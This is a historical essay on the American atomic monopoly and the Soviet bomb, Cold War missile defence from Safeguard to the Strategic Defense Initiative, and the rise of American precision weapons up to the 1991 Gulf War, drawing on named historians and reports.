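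Many of the Manhattan Project's physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought highly of them. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviet Union might need six years to build a bomb. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz worked through what a country would need to build one and concluded in 1946 that it would take five years. Two of the project's scientific leaders expected the American monopoly to last much longer. Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970, and Robert Oppenheimer wrote the same year that it would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later called "a bad guess".

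According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the CIA's forecasts of a Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as its analysts did more work. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948 they told President Truman, in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), that mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan.

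An American weather plane picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test on 3 September. The CIA's analysts were so cut off from the scientists studying the dust that on 20 September they issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb (Burr 2009). Truman announced the test three days later.

### Why the best-informed forecasters did worst

Gordin found that people with more secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly, and so made larger errors. Groves knew, as most other forecasters did not, that an Anglo-American trust he had helped to set up controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and could not see how a country in ruins would build a whole new industry.

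Uranium proved fairly common once people looked for it, but Groves was right that ore and industry would be the main obstacles. He misjudged Stalin, who was willing to put the bomb ahead of the basic needs of an impoverished population. The low end of his October range, five years for an all-out effort, was only about a year too long.

The CIA's analysts also assumed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, despite evidence against it. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to produce 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which implied that the Soviet Union could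 not have that much ore. They also thought the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying.

The forecasters' agreement on "five years" made the estimate look more reliable than it was. The phrase could mean five years until Soviet scientists understood the bomb, until they tested one, or until they had enough bombs to fight a war, so forecasters who gave the same number could be predicting different things. Gordin also points out that people who said five years in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

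Knowing less did not necessarily make for better forecasts. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who knew few of the secrets, guessed in December 1945 that the Soviet Union might need only two years to build an atomic bomb, which was about 20 months too short. The physicists were also partly lucky, because they thought the science was the hard part, but the mines and factories held the Soviet Union back.

Overconfidence then made the forecasts harder to correct. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how the United States dismantled much of its wartime atomic intelligence organisation and rebuilt it slowly, because officials assumed they had years to spare. Poor intelligence produced more reassuring estimates, which reduced the pressure to improve the intelligence.

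### How the Soviet Union built its bomb

In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium, but the German invasion stopped their work before they could publish it. Stalin approved a small research project under the physicist Igor Kurchatov in September 1942. In early 1945 the project still employed no more than about a thousand people, according to the historian David Holloway (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

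Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority and put Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the secret police, in charge. By 1951 more than 600,000 people, many of them prisoners, worked on the project. About half searched for or mined uranium, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe, and over 200,000 worked in construction.

Western control of uranium slowed the Soviet bomb project but did not stop it. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt, and Kurchatov thought this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The reactor started up in December 1946, and that same year prospectors found large uranium deposits in the mountains on the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

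Spies helped Kurchatov a great deal. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Fuchs explained why plutonium would not work in the simplest type of bomb and described how to set it off by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the metal until a chain reaction starts. The first Soviet bomb followed the design of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

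Holloway thinks spying saved the Soviet bomb project "months or even years", in the words of a Carnegie Corporation summary (1995). Burr puts the saving at a year or two, and an article from the Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can measure it, because Soviet scientists repeated the work themselves and the Los Alamos designs were little help in making plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes most of the effort in building a bomb. Kurchatov had hoped to finish in 1947, but problems with the first plutonium production reactor shut it down for a year.

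If spying did save the Soviet programme two years, then without it the Soviets would have tested a bomb in about 1951, as Bethe and Seitz expected. The CIA's estimate would still have been wrong by about two years.

### How thin the monopoly was

The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Few people in the government knew how many there were. The figures are from the political scientist Paul Avey's chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, which also describes how difficult the bombs would have been to use.

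From 1946 to mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs. All were from one unit in New Mexico, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble a single bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, late that year, he ordered a practice attack. No crew hit the target. On half of the 303 runs the bomb would have landed more than 10,100 feet (nearly two miles) away, too far for a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima to destroy the target.

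In September 1945 the Army Air Forces' *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945) called for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The planners reached the larger figure by allotting about three bombs to each of 66 Soviet cities and 20 to other targets, then roughly doubling the total because they expected only 48 per cent of the bombs to be effective. Groves thought the numbers excessive, since a bomb could ruin a city without flattening all of it. The United States did not have the minimum of 123 until 1949, the year its monopoly ended.

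The Soviet Union also had a much larger army in Europe. It had about 175 divisions, while the British estimated in March 1949 that the West could muster only about ten against an attack. American planners expected the Red Army to overrun continental Europe within six months, or perhaps two. They intended to retreat to Britain and Egypt, bomb Soviet industry and then raise an army to retake the Continent, much as in the Second World War. They did not expect atomic bombs alone to win the war.

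The *Harmon Report* (1949), a military study of a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities, also concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The Soviet Union had recently won the war against Germany despite losing 26 or 27 million people.

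### What the monopoly bought

The bomb did not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. Communist governments loyal to Moscow took full control in Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Czechoslovakia while the United States was the only nuclear power. At a conference in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he kept stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Molotov would not give way over Romania and Bulgaria. Radchenko's *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* quotes Stalin's instruction to Molotov to display "complete adamancy".

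The monopoly also failed to prevent the first direct confrontation of the Cold War. The wartime allies had divided Germany into four occupation zones. They also shared Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. In June 1948, as the Western powers prepared to create a West German state, the Soviet Union cut their road, rail and water routes to the city. Stalin hoped to make them abandon their plans for Germany or leave Berlin. Instead, the Western powers supplied their half of the city by air.

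Avey argues that American nuclear weapons still made Stalin more cautious during the Berlin blockade. Soviet forces did not attack the airlift's planes or jam their radar, and Soviet officers kept working with Western ones at the centre that managed the air routes. West Berliners could still buy food and coal from the Soviet zone. The Red Army made no preparations for a wider war. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers, and he failed to prevent the creation of West Germany.

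Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American nuclear attack when they made decisions about Berlin. He relies on their behaviour and on what they said at other times. A few days after the blockade began, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, mainly for Moscow, and in 1950 Stalin worried that even a few atomic bombs could destroy the city. The best-known American threat of the crisis, the sending of 60 B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948, probably had no effect, because none of them could carry atomic bombs and Soviet intelligence probably knew it.

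Radchenko is more sceptical. In August 1945 Stalin cancelled a landing on Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands, two days before it was due to start. Avey counts this among the occasions when Stalin avoided a confrontation. Radchenko thinks Stalin still hoped to cooperate with the United States and did not want to endanger the gains his allies had promised him at the Yalta conference. That November, Stalin told the Polish communist leader that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars.

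These accounts can be reconciled, because a government can refuse to make concessions and still take care to avoid a war. Holloway, whom Avey quotes, concluded that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force and less willing to compromise, "for fear of seeming weak". Stalin's behavior after the monopoly ended supports the point about restraint. In early 1950, a few months after the Soviet test, he agreed to North Korea's plan to invade the South. Burr says the bomb emboldened him, although the communist victory in China in 1949 must also have mattered.

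### If the United States had used the bomb ruthlessly

The American government did not want to use its monopoly, and a more ruthless one might have gained much more from it. The Soviet Union had no means of attacking American factories, so the United States could have kept making bombs throughout a war. Its stockpile more than tripled in 1949 alone, and its economy was nearly three times the size of the Soviet Union's. It could have demanded that Stalin give up his atomic programme and bombed Soviet cities until he agreed. Stalin took the danger seriously. After the first Soviet test in 1949, he said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or eighteen months later, an atomic bomb might have been "tested" on the Soviet Union.

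Some people in the West called for war or the threat of it. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking early. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace, but the government disowned his speech. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week.

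For most of the monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to carry out such a threat. By 1949 it had enough for a devastating bombing campaign, but its bombers lacked fighter escorts and detailed information about their targets, and the Red Army could have occupied Western Europe in the meantime. Nobody knew how much destruction would make the Soviet government give in. The Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group later studied an attack that wiped out 118 of the 134 largest Soviet cities, and still could not say whether the survivors would stop fighting.

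The United States would probably have won a long war that began in 1949 or 1950. It is doubtful that this amounts to a decisive advantage, since the United States would have had to reconquer Europe and then keep a vast, hostile country from building a bomb later. In Powell's model, a declining state attacks only when the power it expects to lose is large compared with the losses from fighting, and here those losses would have been enormous. Officials' mistaken forecasts may also have helped keep the peace, because those who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had less reason to consider war in 1949.

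### The hydrogen bomb

In January 1950 Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering work on a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of hydrogen atoms. The United States tested the first full-scale device, Mike, on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as more than 10 million tons of TNT, over twice the combined yield of the 170 bombs the United States had in 1949. But no aircraft could have dropped it, because it weighed about 80 tons, much of it equipment for keeping the hydrogen fuel cold enough to stay liquid.

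The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb on 12 August 1953, nine months after Mike. Unlike Mike, it was small enough for an aircraft to carry. It released 400 kilotons, less than a twentieth as much as Mike, and worked quite differently. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) explains the design. Soviet designers had wrapped layers of uranium and solid fusion fuel around a uranium core, and named the bomb *Sloika* after a layered pastry. Ordinary explosives compressed the whole ball but were too weak to compress a much larger one, so the designers could not easily make the bomb more powerful.

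Mike had two separate stages. A fission bomb exploded at one end of a heavy case, and its radiation compressed a capsule of fusion fuel at the other end far more than ordinary explosives could. All modern hydrogen bombs use this basic design because designers can make the second stage much larger. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955. It released 1.6 megatons, about half of what the design could produce, and fitted into the same casing as the *Sloika*.

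The Soviet lag was therefore nine months or about three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Bethe dismissed the *Sloika* as "a glorified booster", meaning a fission bomb with some help from fusion. Carson Mark, another American weapons designer, saw no reason not to call it a hydrogen bomb. The distinction would have mattered little to a city under attack. Three years is the better measure of technical progress, although the United States had no two-stage bomb that an aircraft could drop until 1954.

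Spying probably helped much less this time. Fuchs had passed on American ideas from 1946, but the main one did not work. Shortly before the 1955 test, Soviet scientists told their leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the two-stage principle, though they suspected it from the size of American explosions. Holloway takes this as evidence that the Soviet scientists worked out the principle themselves. Wellerstein and Geist suspect that the scientists' experience with the *Sloika* helped.

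### From superiority to mutual vulnerability

The first Soviet test did not give the Soviet Union a second-strike capability. By the end of 1951 it had only a handful of deliverable bombs, and it did not produce many until 1953. Its main bomber, the Tu-4, was a copy of the American B-29. The US Air Force estimated that the Tu-4 could attack the north-west of the United States and return home, but could reach targets further east only on a one-way flight.

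The American nuclear arsenal was growing much faster than the Soviet one. Holloway described a Russian study that found the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with the thousand or so fission bombs it had in 1953. By 1957 the United States had about 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a "radioactive desert". The United States thus became able to destroy the Soviet Union several years after losing its monopoly, when the Soviet Union could already devastate Western Europe and perhaps some American cities in return.

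For most of the 1950s the Soviet stockpile was only about a tenth the size of the American one. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, but had only a few dozen in service during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had far more weapons, and by one estimate an American war plan of the period would have killed about 600 million people. But President Kennedy could not be sure of destroying every Soviet missile and bomber before any reached the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told his generals in 1959 that "even victory in war can be catastrophic".

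After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet government decided to build as large a nuclear arsenal as the United States had. Holloway thinks it wanted Washington to treat it as an equal more than it wanted to hit any particular set of targets. By the end of the 1960s, the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles in hardened underground silos and a growing number on submarines at sea, which gave it a secure second-strike capability. It had taken four years to copy the bomb and almost twenty more to make sure it could retaliate. Neither country could now attack the other without risking its own destruction, unless it found a way to stop missiles in flight.

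## Missile defence in the Cold War: Safeguard and the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1967–1993

A defence that stopped missiles in flight would have been a greater advantage than any new bomb, because the country that had it could threaten its rival with nuclear weapons and have little to fear in return. The United States had been in that position during its atomic monopoly, but with far fewer weapons than it had by the late 1960s.

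### Boost, midcourse and terminal interception

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022) divides the flight into three phases, and the defender has a different problem in each.

A missile's boost phase, when its engines are still burning, lasts three to five minutes. Satellites can easily see the exhaust, and a single hit at this stage destroys every warhead and decoy on board. But an interceptor must be very close to reach the missile in time. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are out of range of the launch site at any given moment, and the defender has to buy many more than it can use. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the space-based interceptors in Golden Dome, the current American programme.

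In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender more time, but there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon travels exactly like a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. The air slows light decoys much more than warheads, so the defence can tell them apart. Because this phase lasts less than a minute, each interceptor can protect only a small area around its base.

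### How many warheads get through

Suppose that *N* warheads attack and the defender fires *k* interceptors at each one. Every interceptor has a probability *p* of destroying its target. If the shots are independent, the expected number of warheads that get through is

*N*(1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a defender fires two interceptors at each of 1,000 warheads (*k* = 2), and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target (*p* = 0.8), each warhead has a 4 per cent chance of surviving. The defender uses 2,000 interceptors, and an average of 40 warheads still get through. Firing four at each warhead would reduce the average to 1.6, but there would still be about an 80 per cent chance that at least one got through, and one warhead over a large American city could kill a million people.

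The same defence works far better if the country that has it strikes first. If that strike destroys 950 of the other side's 1,000 warheads on the ground, the defence lets through only two of the remaining 50. A defence that could not stop a full attack therefore still alarmed the other side. Pavel Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders probably valued their own defences for this reason. They viewed American defences the same way.

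Decoys make defence much harder. If each of the 1,000 warheads travels with nine decoys that look just like it, the defender needs 20,000 interceptors to get the same result. With only 2,000, it can at best fire one shot at every fifth object, and 840 warheads get through.

Better sensors help, but they also make mistakes. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, explains that a defender who is quick to dismiss objects as decoys will ignore some real warheads, while one who is slow to dismiss them will waste interceptors. If the defender's sensors recognise 90 per cent of the decoys but mistake 5 per cent of the warheads for decoys, it has 1,850 targets and needs 3,700 interceptors. Of the 88 warheads that get through, 38 survive two shots each and the defender never shoots at the other 50, so extra interceptors cannot reduce the total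 below 50.

Wilkening calls this a common-mode failure, meaning one that makes every shot at a target fail. A fault in the central computer would be even more dangerous. If the whole system has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the average number of warheads that get through is again 88, but in that 5 per cent of cases all 1,000 do.

The chance that one interceptor destroys its target, *p*, is also hard to know before a war. Designers in the 1990s expected about 0.8 to 0.85. When American Patriot interceptors fired at Iraqi missiles in 1991, *p* was apparently between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly lower, partly because the Iraqi missiles were badly made and broke up and swerved by accident. At *p* = 0.25, if two interceptors were fired at each of 1,000 warheads, about 563 warheads would get through.

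An attacker can also send more objects at once than the radars can track, or aim its first warheads at the radars. A defence with hundreds of interceptors may depend on one or two radars to guide them.

### Sentinel, Safeguard and the 1972 treaty

In 1967 the American government announced Sentinel, a system to protect cities from missile attack. President Richard Nixon replaced it in March 1969 with a smaller system, Safeguard, to protect missile silos and bomber bases. Protecting these was much easier than protecting cities, because a country can still retaliate if only some of its missiles survive. The change also meant that the United States was now defending its ability to strike back rather than trying to escape retaliation.

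*Missile Defense* (Schwartz, 1997) puts the expected cost of Safeguard at $10.3 billion, or $43.2 billion in 1996 prices. The Senate approved the first phase in August 1969 only because Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke a tie.

The Army finished one Safeguard site, at Nekoma in North Dakota. According to nuclearabms.info, it had 30 Spartan interceptors to stop incoming warheads above the atmosphere and 70 Sprints to stop any that got past them. Both types carried nuclear warheads. One large radar at Nekoma guided them all, and another further north gave early warning. In Pacific tests from 1970 to 1974, Safeguard met its objectives 47 times out of 54, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1975* (1978).

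The Soviet Union could defeat Safeguard without any advance in technology, by putting more warheads on each missile. Ten missiles with ten warheads each would match Safeguard's 100 interceptors, before counting decoys. The United States had introduced multiple warheads in 1970, partly to get past Soviet defences, and the Soviet Union followed about five years later.

Analysts concluded in the 1960s that adding warheads was much cheaper than adding defences. *Star Wars* (Donohue, 1994) describes this as a major reason why the United States accepted the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed each superpower two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. In effect, both countries agreed to stay vulnerable so that neither would need to keep adding missiles to overcome the other's defences.

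Safeguard began limited operations in April 1975 and became fully operational on 1 October. The next day, Congress voted for the first time to close it. The House Appropriations Committee had concluded that Soviet multiple warheads would leave its usefulness "essentially nullified", and Army officials were already planning to shut it down the following July. The interceptors went out of service in February 1976, after about ten months on alert, including only four at full strength, but the Army kept the early-warning radar. The programme had cost nearly $6 billion.

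### Reagan's speech and the laser weapons

President Ronald Reagan returned to the idea of defending the whole country in a speech on 23 March 1983. He granted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades (Reagan, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, 1983). He then asked scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete" (Time, *Reagan for the Defense*), but warned that the task might not be finished by the end of the century (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *They Called It Star Wars*). The next day Senator Edward Kennedy attacked the president's "reckless 'Star Wars' schemes", and the nickname stuck.

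It was mainly Soviet leaders who expected the Strategic Defense Initiative to give its owner a decisive advantage. Reagan did not promise the United States power over the Soviet Union, and his officials later described the move from missiles to defences as a "cooperative endeavor" with Moscow (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) formally began in 1984. Much of the early excitement was about beam weapons, which could reach a rising missile almost instantly. The most exotic was the X-ray laser, which would take its energy from a nuclear explosion and destroy itself as it fired. Because it was light for its power, a country could launch it into space at the last moment instead of keeping it in orbit.

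In 1987 a group of physicists, several of them from weapons laboratories, assessed beam weapons for missile defence in the American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*. They confirmed that an X-ray laser had worked but found that nobody had shown a militarily useful one was possible. Chemical lasers, the closest to being ready, had produced a little over 200 kilowatts and needed at least a hundred times more power. Excimer lasers needed ten thousand times more energy per pulse. The group thought it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to find out whether beam weapons could work.

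They also examined what would happen if the beams worked. The Soviet Union could launch half a million or more warheads and decoys. A boost-phase defence that was 80 per cent effective would leave at least 100,000 of them for the later layers to track. If that overloaded the system, its performance would collapse suddenly rather than decline gradually. Laser stations in orbit would be easy targets, because they follow predictable paths and their mirrors are more fragile than a missile. A Soviet laser too weak to destroy missiles could still damage the stations.

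The argument over beam weapons continued after the APS report. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos was much more optimistic than the report, and he disputed ten technical points with Bloembergen and Patel in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*. SDI's managers had also turned towards interceptors that destroy a target by hitting it, which the APS physicists had not been asked to assess. But a Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had reached a conclusion similar to the report's, that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

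### Nitze's test and Brilliant Pebbles

In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set out conditions for deploying a missile defence. It had to be technically feasible, able to survive an attack on itself, and "cost-effective at the margin". The last condition meant that stopping each additional Soviet warhead had to cost the United States less than the warhead cost the Soviet Union. Otherwise the Soviet Union could offset any improvement in the defence for less than the United States had spent on it.

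Between 1984 and 1986, Donohue led a study at RAND, a research institute, that applied the cost test to SDI. The team made several favourable assumptions, including that the sensors could tell every warhead from every light decoy and that the satellites would last 15 years without a failure. Even so, the United States would have had to spend between $1.50 and $5.80 to offset each extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on attack. The cost was highest when the goal was to protect 90 per cent of the targets of a Soviet attack.

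Supporters of SDI objected to such comparisons. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued in 1985 that most countermeasures would be more expensive and less effective than critics claimed. It singled out a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 per cent as much as the shield. That claim deserved criticism, but RAND's result did not depend on it, because Donohue's team had assumed only that the Soviet Union would build more missiles and warheads, with small changes to existing designs.

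The only version that passed RAND's test needed interceptors weighing 30 kilograms instead of 400, which would make the defence cheaper than the attack, but Donohue was very unsure that engineers could achieve this. SDI's managers then concentrated on a similar idea called Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors that would each orbit and find targets on its own. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* reported in 1989 that each would weigh 100 pounds, or about 45 kilograms, and cost less than $500,000. A former head of SDI estimated that the whole system would cost $25 billion, compared with $69 billion for the previous design. Each Pebble would still have been 50 percent heavier than the interceptor that passed RAND's test, and the Soviet Union would have had years to prepare for them.

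### How Moscow responded

Podvig reconstructed the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Soviet leadership first planned to copy SDI. In July 1985 it approved a huge research programme on ground- and space-based defences, to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it. Most of the projects were older ones that the defence industry had repackaged to get more money. In May 1987 the Soviet Union launched *Skif-DM*, a largely empty mock-up of a laser station, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. By September, work on its successor had stopped.

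By then the government had turned to countermeasures. Two days after Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American shield. The resulting plans, from July 1987, included:

- engines that would burn out sooner, leaving less time for boost-phase interception
- missiles that rotated to spread a laser's heat
- new decoys, and warheads that glided through the atmosphere
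- a missile that would split early in its flight into as many as ten separate rocket stages
- weapons to destroy the satellites on which the shield depended

Most of the Soviet countermeasures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. The Soviet Union never put the missile measures into service, mainly because they were intended only for use if the two countries failed to agree on arms cuts or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Its forces were also midway through a modernisation cycle, so any new measures would have had to wait for the next generation of missiles, due in about the mid-1990s. It did deploy an improved anti-satellite weapon in April 1991, which Russia retired in August 1993.

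Podvig found no evidence for the popular argument that SDI helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union by forcing it into a race it could not afford. Military spending was a heavy burden, but the most expensive projects in the Soviet response had started long before Reagan's speech, and most of the others existed only on paper. Podvig drew on one official's papers, which cannot show everything Soviet leaders feared but should record any large rise in spending.

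### Reykjavik and the case for bargaining power

The case that SDI gave the United States bargaining power is stronger. The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in late 1983, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, later credited SDI with helping to bring it back. The Soviets insisted that the new talks cover weapons in space. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons if Reagan would limit SDI. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. SDI was still a research programme with no working weapon, but it had become the main obstacle to what would have been the largest arms deal of the Cold War. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes that the programme played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

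SDI could serve as a bargaining chip only if Reagan was willing to trade it. In February 1985, Kenneth Dam, Shultz's deputy, wrote in a private note, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that SDI and deep arms reductions were "both articles of faith with the President", and that officials could not explain how to pursue both. Soviet negotiators were saying that SDI would force them to build more missiles.

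Podvig thinks SDI delayed agreement, because Soviet leaders wanted cuts anyway and saw the programme as an obstacle to remove first. They did not change their main positions in order to return to the talks. In 1987 they stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig's documents suggest that Moscow dropped this demand because it had become confident that it could defeat the shield cheaply, though supporters can point out that the United States got the treaty without giving up SDI. The programme certainly got Gorbachev's attention, but it is hard to identify a Soviet concession that resulted from it.

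In May 1993 the American defence secretary, Les Aspin, announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and made defence against shorter-range missiles the priority. SDI had cost more than $30 billion, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. The United States spent nearly $1.1 billion on Brilliant Pebbles before the programme's managers ordered the contractors to stop work that December. One Soviet countermeasure, a gliding warhead tested twice in 1990, outlasted SDI, and Russia tested it again in February 2004 in response to a new American missile defence.

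## Precision weapons and American conventional superiority, 1973–2026

In the years when the United States had no shield against a full Soviet attack, it learned to make conventional bombs and missiles accurate. In 1944, about half the bombs the American Eighth Air Force dropped landed more than 3,500 feet from the aiming point, according to the 2016 Pentagon speech *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*. By 1972, American aircraft were dropping thousands of laser-guided bombs over Vietnam. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, guided missiles destroyed large numbers of tanks and aircraft.

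### The Second Offset and Assault Breaker

William Perry, quoted in War on the Rocks' *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes*, estimated that in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal equal to America's and about a threefold advantage in conventional weapons. Perry ran weapons research at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981 under the defence secretary, Harold Brown.

President Eisenhower had relied on small battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for the size of the Soviet army. This threat became hard to believe once the Soviet Union could reply in kind. Brown and Perry turned instead to better sensors, guided weapons and stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials reflect very little radar. *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls Eisenhower's policy the First Offset Strategy and Brown and Perry's the Second. According to Air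 & Space Forces Magazine, Perry told Congress that the aim was to hit any target American forces could see and destroy any target they could hit.

The central experiment was Assault Breaker, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 1978. Soviet armies planned to attack in successive waves. The first would break through NATO's defences and the later ones would advance through the gap. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* explains that Assault Breaker was meant to destroy the later waves before they arrived. An aircraft would use a new radar, Pave Mover, to look for vehicles moving far behind the front. A ground station would combine the radar data with other intelligence and choose the targets. Missiles would fly to the area and release small guided munitions to attack the tanks.

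Military writers call such a combination of sensors, command posts and weapons a battle network. The Pentagon speech describes Britain's air defences of 1940 as the first modern one, although their guns and fighters fired unguided ammunition. The parts are of little use separately, because a missile with a range of 100 miles needs something to find a target that far away and report its position before the target moves.

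Assault Breaker cost just over $200 million. In its last test, in 1982, it scored five direct hits on five tanks, but the tanks were stationary and nobody was trying to interfere. Assault Breaker never entered service as a single system, but the Air Force developed its radar into an aircraft called JSTARS, and the Army developed its missile into ATACMS.

Some officers resisted the new weapons. The Air Force worried that cloud over Europe would hide targets from guided bombs. Perry had to supervise the F-117 stealth aircraft program himself because some Air Force generals doubted that stealth would work.

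### Ogarkov's warning

Soviet officers took the idea more seriously than many Americans did, and called the American system a reconnaissance-strike complex. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, told the army newspaper *Red Star* in May 1984 that new technology was making conventional weapons "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces how he developed this argument.

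The comparison has some basis in physics. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its energy, so a bomb that misses by ten times as much needs a thousand times the explosive to do the same damage. A quarter of a ton of explosive 10 metres from a tank does roughly the same damage as 250 tons at 100 metres, and 250 tons is the yield of a very small nuclear weapon. But the equivalence holds for only one target at a time, and the attacker has to find each tank first.

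Ogarkov was urging his own side to modernise, so he had a reason to exaggerate the American threat. But FitzGerald found that other senior commanders made similar claims, and saw no sign of a dispute among them about the need for new technology. Ogarkov did not expect such an advantage to last. He wrote in 1978 that new means of attack had always led to corresponding means of defence, and in 1981 that the main weapons systems changed almost every 10 to 12 years.

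CNAS and the Pentagon speech credit the Second Offset with helping to end the Cold War. Soviet planners were certainly worried, but supporters of SDI make the same claim for their programme, and it is no easier to prove for the Second Offset.

### The 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 17 January 1991 an American-led coalition began a 43-day air campaign, and its main ground attack took only the last 100 hours. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967. The United States lost 148 people to hostile action and 235 to other causes, including deaths during the build-up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *American War and Military Operations Casualties* (2020). The most accurate published forecast of casualties was at least three times too high, and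 most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

In the 1991 Gulf War, television viewers saw laser-guided bombs fly into individual buildings, but guided weapons made up only 8 per cent of the munitions by weight. They accounted for 84 per cent of the cost, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996).

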